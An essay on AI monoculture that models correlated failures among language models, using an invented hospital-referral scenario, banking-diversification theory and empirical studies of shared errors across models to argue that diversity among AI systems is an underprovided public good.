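# Diversity Among AI Systems as an Underprovided Public Good

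## What it means to call AI diversity a public good

Diversity among AI systems is the extent to which the people and institutions in a field rely on systems that do not all fail together. There is an economic argument that markets will supply too little of it, because a working alternative protects everyone while the cost falls on whoever builds or uses it.

Suppose that all ten hospitals in a region use one company's language model to sort referrals by urgency, and one day the model stops working. Or it keeps running but misreads a common abbreviation, so urgent patients drop down the list at all ten hospitals. This is worse because nobody notices for three days. Years ago, the hospitals would have gone back to using clerks and junior doctors. But the clerks have left and the junior doctors have never sorted referrals by hand, so only another AI system can take over. Someone must already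 have built that system, kept it up to date and left enough spare capacity to handle the sudden extra work from ten hospitals.

The hospital example is invented, but most of the conditions it describes are real. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) names healthcare and finance among the sectors where a problem with one widely used model could cause failures across the whole system. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes a similar situation in British finance, where firms that build on the same few external models share a dependency that no single firm can see from its own position or remove with its own controls. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate by Tully and colleagues that three companies held 88 per cent of the market for businesses' API access to language models by late 2025.

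The loss of skill is the least well-supported part of this example. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the next edition of the same international assessment, mentions initial findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking, but these don't show that a hospital can no longer sort its own referrals. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) offers a theory of how such a loss might happen. In its model, a person who hands thinking over to an AI considers the future harm to their own skills, but not the harm to everyone else who benefits from a population able to check what AI systems produce. Staff who can still do the work are a second system that probably fails for different reasons than the AI does.

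### The terms

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses *monoculture* to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. That definition is slightly too narrow for the hospitals, since two models with different names and the same blind spot would leave them no better off than a single model. Here, a monoculture is a state in which most users in a field rely on one AI system, or on systems that fail together, and a *polyculture* is one in which different users rely on systems whose failures are at least partly independent.

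A *fallback* is a system that can take over a task when the usual one fails or its supplier withdraws it. *Correlated failure* means that two systems fail together more often than their separate failure rates would produce by chance. If each fails on one day in a hundred, chance alone would make both fail on one day in ten thousand, so their failures are correlated if both fail on the same day more often than that.

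An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the one who chooses. When the tenth hospital in a region picks the model that the other nine already use, the region loses the last hospital that might have kept working if that model failed, but the hospital's budget doesn't include this loss. The hospital could also *diversify*, meaning spread its own risk over several systems, but that alone doesn't make the region a polyculture. If all ten hospitals sign with the same first and second suppliers, each has diversified, yet they will all turn to the second supplier at the same time when the first one fails.

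### Which part of it is a public good

Economists classify goods by two tests. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the provider can shut out people who do not pay. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, set out the four combinations: a private good is both (an oil reserve), a club good is only excludable (a satellite network), a common good is only rivalrous (ocean fish), and a *public good* is neither (a stable climate). The paper is about AI safety in general, not diversity, but the same tests apply. The term "AI diversity" causes confusion because it can refer to a backup contract, a lower risk for the whole region, or an actual spare system, and the tests give different results for each.

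A hospital's contract with a second supplier is a private good. Capacity reserved for one hospital cannot serve another at the same time, and the supplier will cut off a hospital that stops paying. Because the hospital pays for the contract and gets most of the benefit, the theory of public goods does not predict that hospitals will buy too few of these contracts, though they may do so for other reasons.

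The public good is the lower chance that everyone fails at once. Suppose three of the ten hospitals run a different model. On the bad Monday, those three can still sort referrals and accept patients from elsewhere. If the main model is misreading referrals rather than down, somebody may notice that the three hospitals' urgent lists look nothing like those of the other seven. Everyone in the region faces a smaller risk of having no working hospital. One resident's benefit doesn't reduce another's, and the three hospitals can't withhold it from the other seven's patients. But the three are worse off themselves if their model is less accurate or more expensive. Each hospital would therefore prefer that another one use the different model, which is the free-riding that Blomquist and colleagues expect with safety measures generally.

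The beds in the three working hospitals, however, are rivalrous and may run out by noon on the day of a failure. The public good is the reduced risk beforehand, and it is public only to the people whose care depends on those hospitals.

An independent system maintained with spare capacity is only partly a public good. Any number of users can share its know-how (the design, the training methods, the trained model itself) without using it up, although the owner can also keep it secret. Its machines can serve only a limited number of users. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, call language models quasi-public goods for roughly this reason. The models are non-rivalrous up to a congestion point, and excludable only as far as the developer chooses, since some developers sell controlled access and others release the model under an open licence. They measure how uncongested a model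 is as *q\**/(*q\** + *Q*), where *q\** is the congestion point and *Q* the current number of users. If a fallback has a congestion point of 10 and one hospital uses it, the ratio is 10/11, or 0.91. With ten hospitals the ratio drops to 0.5, and if ten regions of ten hospitals each use it at once, it drops to about 0.09. The ratio is an index of crowding and does not predict service quality, but it shows the difficulty with fallbacks, whose users all arrive at once. Publishing an independent model for anyone to copy shares the know-how but does not provide the machines to run it.

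### Three different shortages

The claim that there is too little AI diversity can mean that there are too few developers, that their models are too alike, or that there is too little spare capacity. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

The scarcity of developers is the easiest to document. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 attributes it to high entry costs and a self-reinforcing advantage for market leaders, who can train new models on data from the users of their old ones. In that report's second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and report that it has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. But a market share such as Tully and colleagues' 88 per cent measures how concentrated supply is, and is weak evidence of whether the suppliers' models fail at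 the same time.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and concludes that counting providers or model families may overstate effective diversity. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company, so adding providers did not address the main driver of joint failure. The paper simulates only one kind of market and acknowledges that the pattern may not hold in other domains. If it does, subsidizing a fourth developer could relieve a shortage of suppliers without relieving the shortage of diversity.

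Spare capacity can be short even when the other two conditions are met. If two developers had fully independent models but both ran their machines near full load, hospitals that needed to switch from one to the other would be unable to, and neither a count of suppliers nor a test of correlation would show the problem.

### From Windows to language models

The worry is older than language models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and five other security specialists (2003) raised it about Microsoft Windows, which by one market-research count made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They distinguished redundancy from diversity. Redundancy, meaning more copies of the same thing, guards cheaply against random faults, because when one server dies another takes over. It does almost nothing against an attack that works on every copy, as the NIMDA and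 Slammer worms did. Only a different kind of machine helps against such attacks. They argued that if governments could not change Microsoft's conduct, they should declare a market failure and enforce diversity, allowing no operating system on more than half the installed base of a critical industry or a government.

The report's publisher was a trade association that had already pressed regulators about Microsoft's dominance, and the text covers lock-in at least as much as diversity. It still had consequences. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after co-authoring the report, and three years later Microsoft announced that it would add code-scrambling diversity to Windows Vista to make it more resistant to worms. Microsoft's plan matters for AI because a single developer was trying to produce some of the independence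 that Geer and colleagues had wanted from several developers.

Schneier (2010), one of the seven, still thought monoculture dangerous in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, but he found three flaws in the original argument. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, patches and settings, which is part of why the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity takes money and expertise, and one system managed by experts can be safer than two managed with mediocre skill. Third, in nature, protection comes from having hundreds of varieties, so two are little better than one, and every additional kind of machine gives an attacker another way in.

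The first flaw looks weaker for AI models that a supplier runs centrally, since a customer's own firewall doesn't help when the supplier's service goes down. Local differences in instructions and checking may still help with wrong answers. The last point depends on which harm one fears. More kinds of system mean more exposure if any single breach would be a disaster, but if the main danger is everyone failing together, a second kind of system helps even when it fails fairly often on its own.

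Kleinberg and Raghavan shifted the discussion from system failures to ordinary decisions by showing that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even when nothing malfunctions. In a later international assessment, Bengio and colleagues returned to the risk of outages. They warn that relying on a few models creates single points of failure, because a fault in one can spread to all the healthcare, finance and education applications built on it. They add that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways.

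### Whether anyone has proved it

None of these works proves the whole claim. Bengio and colleagues nearly state both halves of it, but separately. They discuss single points of failure under institutional design and coordination, while their discussion of market failures concerns companies' weak incentives to reduce harm to third parties and does not mention diversity. Blomquist and colleagues explain why markets underprovide safety, but not why they would underprovide variety. The formal theory of monoculture, as *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) notes, has typically dealt with prediction and allocation, such as who gets a job or a loan, and models of hiring do not include a fallback.

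*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) comes closest to a proof. It models financial institutions that choose how far to adopt AI, each maximising its own expected profit minus a penalty for the variance of that profit. Adoption becomes more attractive as others adopt, and the institutions end up in a stable monoculture that leaves them worse off than at the social optimum. The loss comes from correlated noise, which no institution takes into account because most of the damage falls on others. The loss is zero when the correlation is zero and grows as the correlation rises. Past a certain level of adoption, everyday volatility in the model is lower than in a diversified market but volatility in a crisis is higher, so a long calm spell would be poor evidence of safety.

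That result applies to users in one industry, under the model's assumptions. Establishing whether developers would build an independent alternative, and whether anyone would keep it on standby, requires other arguments. The claim that AI diversity is an underprovided public good therefore combines arguments from computer security, game theory and public economics, and it can fail anywhere those arguments connect.

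### What has to be true

A little algebra helps to locate the joints. Let *c* be the *capability cost*, the performance and money that a hospital gives up each year by using anything other than the single best model. Let *b* be what the hospital itself gains from being different, and *e* what everyone else gains. Markets supply too little diversity when

*b* < *c* < *b* + *e*.

The left-hand inequality means that the hospital will not switch on its own, and the right-hand one means that the region would be better off if it did.

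Failures of the alternatives have to be at least partly independent, or *e* approaches zero. Buying from different companies is not enough to ensure this, because their systems can still fail together. If three hospitals all lose their model at the same time, having three hospitals gives no protection against the outage.

The benefits must also go largely to others. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, give a good reason to doubt this for hiring. A firm that looks for information its competitors lack can find strong candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks, and the firm keeps that gain, so *b* may exceed *c* without outside help. They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. But they assess objections about exclusion, people's control over their prospects, and the use of information, not about everyone's systems stopping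 on the same day. A bank that keeps working through such an outage might win customers, but a hospital that does so mostly gets longer queues.

Finally, the total benefit has to exceed the capability cost, *c*. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) maintains that promoting diversity does not mean endorsing inferior models, which would keep *c* low, but Schneier's point about expertise suggests that it will not always be low. In an invented example, a hospital loses £100,000 a year by using the second-best model, gains £20,000 in security for itself and gives its neighbours £150,000 worth. It should switch because the total gain is £170,000, but it will not because its own gain is less than its loss. If its own gain were £120,000, it would switch without a subsidy. If the neighbours gained only £50,000, the region would do better to leave all ten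 hospitals on the same model and accept occasional shared failures.

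## What a second system is worth when failures can coincide

The hospital gave its neighbours £150,000 worth of security only because its model would keep working on days when theirs stopped. To replace that invented figure with a better one, we need to know how often each system fails and how often the systems fail on the same days.

### One user and one fallback

Suppose that a hospital has a main system and a fallback, and that each fails on a fraction *p* of days. Let *r* be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the two systems always fail together. By the definition of correlation for events that either happen or don't, the chance of losing both systems on the same day is

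*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

The first term is plain bad luck. The second is the extra risk from whatever the systems have in common.

The rates, correlations and losses in the worked arithmetic from here on are illustrations, not estimates for real systems. If *p* is 2 per cent and there is no fallback, the hospital has no working system on about seven days a year. With a fallback whose failures are unrelated, the chance drops to 0.04 per cent, or about three and a half hours a year. If *r* is 0.5, the chance is 1.02 per cent, or nearly four days a year.

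How bad a correlation of 0.5 is depends on whether one counts the failures prevented or the failures that remain. The fallback still prevents half as many failures as an independent one would, because the number prevented is proportional to 1 − *r*. But the failures that remain are about 25 times as common as with an independent fallback. On a day when the main system is down, there is a 51 per cent chance that the fallback is down too. An independent fallback that failed every second day would do slightly better, leaving the hospital without a working system 1 per cent of the time.

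All this assumes that the hospital can switch to the fallback. An unrehearsed switchover can reduce the fallback's value as much as a flaw the models share. Suppose the fallback is fully independent but the switchover fails one time in ten, because a password has expired or nobody remembers the procedure. The hospital then has no working system 0.24 per cent of the time, exactly as it would if the switchover always worked but the systems' failures had a correlation of 0.1.

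The hospital also has to notice that the main system has failed. If it runs two systems side by side, a disagreement between them may expose a misread abbreviation, but it does not show which system is wrong. If both make the same mistake, the hospital gets no warning. With three or more systems, the hospital can take a vote. The systems then form an *ensemble*, a single decision procedure that combines several models' outputs.

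Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, worked out how far voting can go when language models answer true-or-false questions. They treat each question as having a hidden difficulty that all the models share, plus some noise particular to each model, and they write ρ for the correlation that the shared part produces. If ρ is zero, the best ensemble of a given size is simply the most accurate models, and choosing for variety gains nothing. If ρ is above zero, the error rate of an ever larger ensemble stops falling at

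Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ),

where ε is each model's own error rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are wrong on 20 per cent of questions, the floor is about 12 per cent at ρ = 0.5 and about 0.4 per cent at ρ = 0.1. (ρ describes the hidden difficulty and not the failures themselves, so it is not interchangeable with *r*.) The floor exists because some questions are hard for everyone, and on those the hundredth model votes with the other ninety-nine.

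Turkmen and his co-authors also give an example from a medical question set. A group of models from several developers, averaging 72 per cent accuracy, correctly answered a question about nerve cells. A group averaging 81 per cent got it wrong because nearly all its members came from one family and shared the error. This is a single question, chosen to illustrate the point, but the hospitals face the same problem on a larger scale.

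### Many users and the effective number of systems

A fallback protects its owner. To see what variety does for a whole region, suppose *N* users are spread evenly over *k* systems and never switch, and the loss to society is the square of the number of users who fail. One failure then causes a loss of 1 unit, ten at once cause a loss of 100, and a hundred at once cause a loss of 10,000.

The square is an assumption, and nearly everything below depends on it. It represents the idea that each further failure adds more harm than the one before, which economists call a *convex* loss. When one hospital loses its model, its neighbours can take its urgent patients, but when ten lose theirs, no neighbours are left to take them.

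The expected value of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. The average number of users who fail is *Np* however the region arranges them, so spreading them out can only reduce the variance. Working that through gives an expected loss of

*N*²[*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*], where *K* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

*K* is the *effective number of systems*, the number of independent systems that would spread the risk as well as the *k* correlated ones. With 100 users and *p* = 2 per cent, the expected loss is 200 if everyone uses one system. Four independent systems reduce it to 53. Four systems with *r* = 0.5 reduce it only to 126.5, because they are equivalent to 1.6 independent systems.

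| Systems, equally used | Expected loss, *r* = 0 | Expected loss, *r* = 0.1 | Expected loss, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 102 | 111.8 | 151 |
| 4 | 53 | 67.7 | 126.5 |
| 10 | 23.6 | 41.2 | 111.8 |
| Limit as *k* grows | 4 | 23.6 | 102 |

*Illustrative figures for 100 users and a 2 per cent failure rate.*

*K* never exceeds 1/*r*, however many systems there are. At a correlation of 0.5, a region could pay for fifty systems and still have the equivalent of fewer than two independent ones. Two independent systems do as well as an unlimited number correlated at 0.5, since both give 102. So the money for a fifth or sixth similar system may be better spent on making the second one different, if there is a known way to do that.

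The table also bears on Schneier's objection that two varieties are little better than one. If failures are independent and the loss is quadratic, the second system removes 98 of the original 200 units of loss, the third about 33 and the fourth about 16, so adding the second helps most. His objection is stronger when the two varieties are alike.

*The Universe of Universes* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate the effective size of a group of models that vote. The formula assumes that the systems are equally used as well as equally correlated. If 70 of the 100 users are on one system and the other 30 are split evenly among three more, the effective number is only 1.9, even if all four systems are fully independent. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* uses a different "effective number" from ecology, called Hill-Shannon diversity. It depends on how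 evenly the population divides among the models, so four equally common models count as four even if they always fail together. It is a reasonable measure of variety, but a region that used it to judge its exposure to a shared failure could badly overestimate its safety.

Adding users is no substitute for adding systems. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make this point in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* about fleets of AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as make predictions. (Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views.) They measure risk by *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases. In their model, when all the agents share one underlying AI model, this loss cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents are added. Similarly, an insurer can spread the risk of house fires by insuring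 more houses, but some of that risk remains if every house has the same wiring. Extra agents don't make good checkers either. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same base model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs.

A single value of *r* also leaves out important information about joint failures. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents defer to one another more under stress, they acquire a common source of failure even without a shared shock, so a correlation measured in calm weeks could be too low for a week of stress. *r* also describes only pairs of systems, so it doesn't determine the chance that more than two systems all fail together. Suppose there are four systems with *p* = 2 per cent and *r* = 0.5. If the correlation comes from a fault that either hits all four or doesn't occur, all four fail about 1 per cent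 of the time. If it comes from conditions that vary gradually in severity, following a beta distribution, the figure is about 0.5 per cent. *K* is 1.6 and the expected loss is 126.5 in both cases, although a total stoppage is about twice as likely in the first.

Attacks also change *p*. Nagaraj and Lee consider an attacker whose gain grows with the number of agents running on a model while the cost of the attack stays the same, which makes a monoculture an attractive target. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a system's failure rate is proportional to its share of users. Four independent systems with equal shares would then each fail 0.5 per cent of the time, and the expected loss would be about 13 instead of 53.

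If total harm is just the sum of individual losses, it doesn't matter on average whether failures coincide. With 100 users and a 2 per cent daily failure rate, an average of two users a day experience a failure, whether they all share one system or each has their own. A monoculture has more days without failures, but its bad days are worse. *Inefficient Diversification* (Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2012) gives a small example with two banks and one depositor who has money in both. Whether the banks fail together matters to her if she is risk-averse, but not if she cares only about the average amount she gets back. If she has 100 in each bank and her well-being is the square root of her money, losing one deposit lowers her well-being by 4.1 units, while losing both lowers it by 14.1, more than three times as much.

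Losses can be convex for at least two reasons. The system may run out of slack, or individual people may have so much at stake that a second loss hurts them more than the first. Neither is obviously true of every use of AI. If a hundred firms lose their marketing copy for an afternoon, the total harm is probably about a hundred times the harm to one firm, and spreading those firms over several models has very little benefit.

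### What one user's departure does for the rest

Now let one of the 100 users leave the shared system for an independent one that is slightly worse, failing 3 per cent of the time. Its own risk rises by a percentage point. The expected loss to society becomes

(99² × 0.02) + (2 × 99 × 0.02 × 0.03) + 0.03 ≈ 196.2,

down from 200. The first term is the shared system's failure, which now strands 99 users, and the other two cover the overlap and the departing user's own failures.

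Measured in units of one user failing alone, the move leaves the departing user 0.01 worse off and the others about 3.84 better off. In the earlier inequality, *b* < *c* < *b* + *e*, *b* is therefore zero, *c* is 0.01 and *e* is about 3.84. If each of the 100 users counts only its own failures, none will move. Yet the expected loss would be lowest, at about 123, with 40 of them on the worse system, even though the average number of users failing each day would rise from 2 to 2.4.

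This is the externality in its purest form, but the result looks almost too good. Under the squared loss, society would still benefit if one user moved to a system that failed 75 per cent of the time. Most of the gain comes from having one fewer user on the shared system, because the hundredth simultaneous failure adds 199 units of harm while a failure on its own adds 1. A health authority that recommended such a system to one of its hospitals would still be to blame for the harm that followed.

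The size of the externality therefore depends heavily on how steeply the harm rises. If the loss grows as the number of failures to the power 1.5, the same move to the 3 per cent system lowers the total expected loss from 20 to about 19.7. This reduction of about 0.3 is still far larger than the 0.01 the move adds to the user's own expected loss. With a power of 1, the move raises the total expected loss from 2 to 2.01. Anyone who claims that diversity is underprovided is also making an assumption about this power, usually without stating its value.

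### When users have their own reason to differ

Unlike the user in that example, users often care how many others fail at the same time. A hospital whose model is down is better off if its neighbours can take patients, and a bank that has to sell assets gets a better price when other banks aren't selling the same ones.

Wagner (2011), in *Systemic liquidation risk and the diversity-diversification trade-off*, models the second case with investors. Selling costs more when others have to sell at the same time, so investors in the model rationally choose different portfolios without being paid to, even though they give up some of the safety that a standard spread of assets would provide.

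A similar assumption changes the result for the 100 users. Suppose each user that fails loses one unit for every user failing that day, including itself. If *n* users fail, each loses *n* and the total is *n*², so the social loss is the same as before, but now the users bear all of it. In a monoculture each expects to lose 2 units a day. The first to leave for the 3 per cent system expects to lose about 0.09. Others will follow until 40 have left, at which point nobody gains by switching. Forty is also the number that minimises the total loss, so in this case the market supplies the right amount of diversity without help.

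This agreement can fail when the alternative has drawbacks besides its failure rate. A user who switches gets only about half of the benefit of the move, and those who stay get the rest. If the failure rate is the only drawback, both shares reach zero at the same point, so the split doesn't matter. But if the alternative also leaves each of its users 1 unit a day worse off, in money or performance, self-interest moves 19 users, when the best number would be about 30.

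Capponi and Weber (2019), in *Systemic Portfolio Diversification*, reach the same kind of result with a much fuller model. In it, banks must sell assets when their debts become too large relative to their capital, and these sales push prices down. Each bank therefore tries to avoid holding what the others hold, but the banks remain more alike than would be best for society because each one ignores the costs that its own sales impose on the others. The banks' holdings differ more when the banks are unequal to begin with, which suggests that diversity would be harder to achieve among ten near-identical hospitals in a region than among a mixed group.

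How much of this applies to AI depends on who suffers when everyone fails at once. If the users suffer, they have a reason to choose different systems, and the shortage of diversity may be small. If the harm falls mostly on patients or borrowers, who have no say in the choice of model, *b* stays near zero and the first calculation is the better guide.

### Banks that all diversify in the same way

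*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011), written after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, is the best-known treatment of the danger that careful users will make the whole system fragile. In its model, each bank divides its money among a set of risky assets and fails if its losses exceed what it can absorb. The cost to society of *n* failures is *n* to the power *s*, where *s* is at least 1. When *s* = 1, the expected cost depends only on the average number of failures, and when *s* = 2, the cost is the square used above.

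An example with two banks and two unrelated assets shows the conflict. Suppose returns are normally distributed and a bank that holds only one asset fails 2 per cent of the time. If each bank holds a different asset, both fail together 0.04 per cent of the time. If each splits its money evenly between the two assets, gains on one partly cover losses on the other, and each bank's chance of failure falls to 0.18 per cent. But the banks now have identical portfolios, so whenever one fails, both do. By reducing their own risk, the banks have made a joint failure more than four times as likely.

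In *Quantifying the Impact of Leveraging and Diversification on Systemic Risk*, Tasca, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2013) consider two banks that each invest in some of a fixed number of unrelated projects. The correlation between the banks equals the share of the projects that each one holds. With ten projects, the correlation is 0.1 if each bank holds one project and 1 if each holds all ten.

Beale and his co-authors found that two quantities, the risk banks carry and how much they differ from one another, largely explain the expected cost of multiple failures. They recommended keeping the safety of diversification while having banks hold different mixes of assets. As Rand told the Harvard Gazette in *A plan for better banking* (2011), "You want the banks to be diversified, but in different ways."

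Spreading risk can still be good for the system. In the two-bank example, splitting the money gives the lower expected cost until *s* reaches about 4.8, because failures of any kind become much rarer. Tasca and his co-authors likewise find a level of diversification above which heavy borrowing no longer raises the risk of joint failure. In a market of 40 projects, that level is between 5 and 22, depending on borrowing and market volatility.

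The answer also depends on how common extreme losses are. Kobayashi (2013), in *Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems*, reworked the model with as many assets as banks. With normally distributed returns, it was better for every bank to hold the same full spread of assets once there were more than four banks. With *fat-tailed* returns, where extreme losses are much more frequent, keeping the banks different was better for any number below 30. In the most extreme case he considers, spreading money across assets makes the banks alike without making any of them safer.

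AI users differ from these banks in one helpful way. A bank with half its money in a bad asset has lost that half, whereas a hospital whose main model fails can move all its work to the fallback. Suppose that all 100 users have the same main system and the same independent fallback, and that the fallback has room for everyone. They lose both only 0.04 per cent of the time, and the expected loss is 4. Splitting the users between the two systems with no switching would leave it at 102. (If the fallback has room for only 50 of them, the expected loss is 53.)

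Rand's advice still improves on this. Four independent systems make six possible pairs, and users could spread evenly across them instead of all choosing the same pair. Each user's risk remains 0.04 per cent, but the expected loss falls from 4 to about 0.7. The region also needs less spare capacity. When one of four equally used systems stops, its 25 users divide among the other three, so each needs room for about eight more. A single shared fallback would need room for all 100.

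In the versions of Kobayashi's model described so far, one bank's failure doesn't cause another's. When he let the banks lend to each other, so that a failure could spread, the best degree of difference between them shrank, and it reached zero once every bank was connected to every other. The connected banks behave like one big bank, so the priority is to prevent the first failure. That favours giving every bank the safest portfolio, even if all the portfolios are the same. AI agents that act on one another's outputs may be in a similar position if an error in one soon spreads to the rest.

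### When any one failure is the disaster

Schneier's warning about extra ways in applies most strongly where one system's failure does harm that the working systems can't make up for, as when a model helps someone make a biological weapon or an agent irreversibly damages a power grid.

If each of four independent systems has a 2 per cent chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single system. The chance that all four fail is about one in six million, but that is irrelevant here because one working system is not enough.

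Making two systems' failures less correlated protects the hospitals but raises the chance that at least one system fails. That chance is 2*p* minus the chance that both fail. At *p* = 2 per cent, it is 3.96 per cent if the systems fail independently, 2.98 per cent if *r* is 0.5, and 2 per cent if they always fail together.

Many cases will involve both dangers. Suppose the loss is still the square of the number of users who fail, but the first failure of the day, whichever system it comes from, adds a fixed harm. Four independent systems remain better than one as long as the fixed harm is below about 2,550 units, roughly the loss from 50 users failing at once. Above that, the monoculture is safer. A region could therefore want several models for reading referrals but very few that can design a pathogen.

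The 7.8 per cent figure is right only if each system is as likely to fail as a single system would be. It may be too high where attackers go after the most popular system. If the failure rate is proportional to a system's share of users, four systems at 0.5 per cent each give a 1.99 per cent chance of at least one failure, which is no worse than with a single system. The figure may also be too low, if four developers each have a quarter of the safety staff that one would have had.

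The risk from extra systems also depends heavily on whether they are in use. A fallback that runs only when the main system is down, on 2 per cent of days, adds little to the risk of an accident in operation. But it can't undo an accident that has already happened, and thieves can copy a stored model even when it is switched off.

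## How independent current AI systems are

The arithmetic so far used invented correlations. Researchers have measured how similar the mistakes of real language models are, mostly using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Benchmarks can reveal only shared wrong answers, but systems can also fail together through an outage, a withdrawal of access or a shared security flaw.

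Two systems can easily share one kind of failure without sharing another. Two hospitals that run copies of the same openly published model in separate data centres will misread the same abbreviations, but a power cut at one data centre leaves the other hospital's copy running. Two unrelated models rented from one cloud company may make different mistakes but go down in the same power cut. If a supplier withdraws a model, the effect depends on who controls the fallback and on what terms. An attack written for one model may or may not work on another, whatever their test scores. So *r* needs a separate value for each kind of failure, and the published measurements help estimate only one of these values.

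### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. One proposal for safety-critical systems was to have separate teams write the same program and use the majority output, on the assumption that the teams would make unrelated mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that assumption. Twenty-seven students from two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide whether radar data justified launching an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million inputs.

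The programs were reliable, failing on average about 7 times in 10,000. But two or more of them failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if their failures had been unrelated. Although the students had worked separately, they tended to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. Joint failures occurred on only about one input in 800, so a second program still gave some protection, but much less than multiplying the separate failure rates would have suggested.

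Language models have a further reason to fail alike, because their developers train them on overlapping text.

### How to measure a shared mistake

The simplest way to measure how independent two models are is to count how often they choose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On a four-option question, two models guessing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

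This percentage measures how often two systems choose the same wrong option when both fail, whereas the correlation *r* depends on how often they fail on the same occasions. Two models could fail independently, so that *r* is zero, and still choose the same wrong option in 60 per cent of the cases where both fail. Using 0.6 as *r* in the formula for joint failure would therefore give a meaningless answer.

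Another method starts from all the questions and subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If two unrelated models are each right 90 per cent of the time, both are right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results match on 82 per cent. The excess over that figure, as a share of the largest possible excess, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

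If the results actually match on 91 per cent of questions, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and they use the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. A score of 0 still means that two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

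Both methods can make unrelated models look correlated when some questions are harder than others. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and no model misses the 50 easy ones. Two unrelated models each have a 40 per cent chance of missing each of the 50 hard ones, so each misses 20 on average. Based on overall accuracy alone, they would be expected to share 4 errors (20 per cent of 20 per cent of 100). They actually share 8 on average, because they only miss hard questions. Both κ and the ordinary correlation are then 0.25. If only the hard questions are counted, the expected number of shared errors is also 8, and the correlation disappears.

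Tempting wrong options have a similar effect on the first method. If one of the three wrong options attracts three-quarters of all errors and the other two split the rest, two unrelated models will choose the same wrong option on 59 per cent of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 33 per cent if errors were spread evenly.

Researchers can correct for this with *item response theory*, a technique from educational testing. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty, and from these the probability that each test-taker answers each question correctly. The relevant correlation is the part that these probabilities don't explain.

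### What the large comparisons found

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using answers already published on two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face. It measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected from random errors | Average agreement found |
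|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

The chance figure is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models there agreed more often than if their errors were random, as did 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A hospital that used one to check the other would have learned very little from the comparison.

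More accurate models agreed more in their errors. On HELM, agreement was about 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, while sharing a developer added only about 2 points. On Hugging Face, where most of the models are openly published, sharing a developer added about 7 points and sharing a basic architecture added about 8, compared with 5 for accuracy.

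Goel and his co-authors found the same trend with their own measure. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, so the trend does not depend on similarities between models from the same developer. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. Mamba, a different internal design, did not seem to be enough to make a model's errors distinctive.

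Both papers rely on multiple-choice tests, and developers have since replaced most of the models. If similarity has continued to rise with accuracy, today's models are more alike than these figures suggest, but neither data set can confirm this.

### How much is left after allowing for difficulty

Goel and colleagues checked whether hard questions explained their result. They found that similarity increased only slightly on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. This check does not rule out difficulty as the explanation, because in the 100-question example difficulty creates all of the apparent similarity even though the models show none within the hard half.

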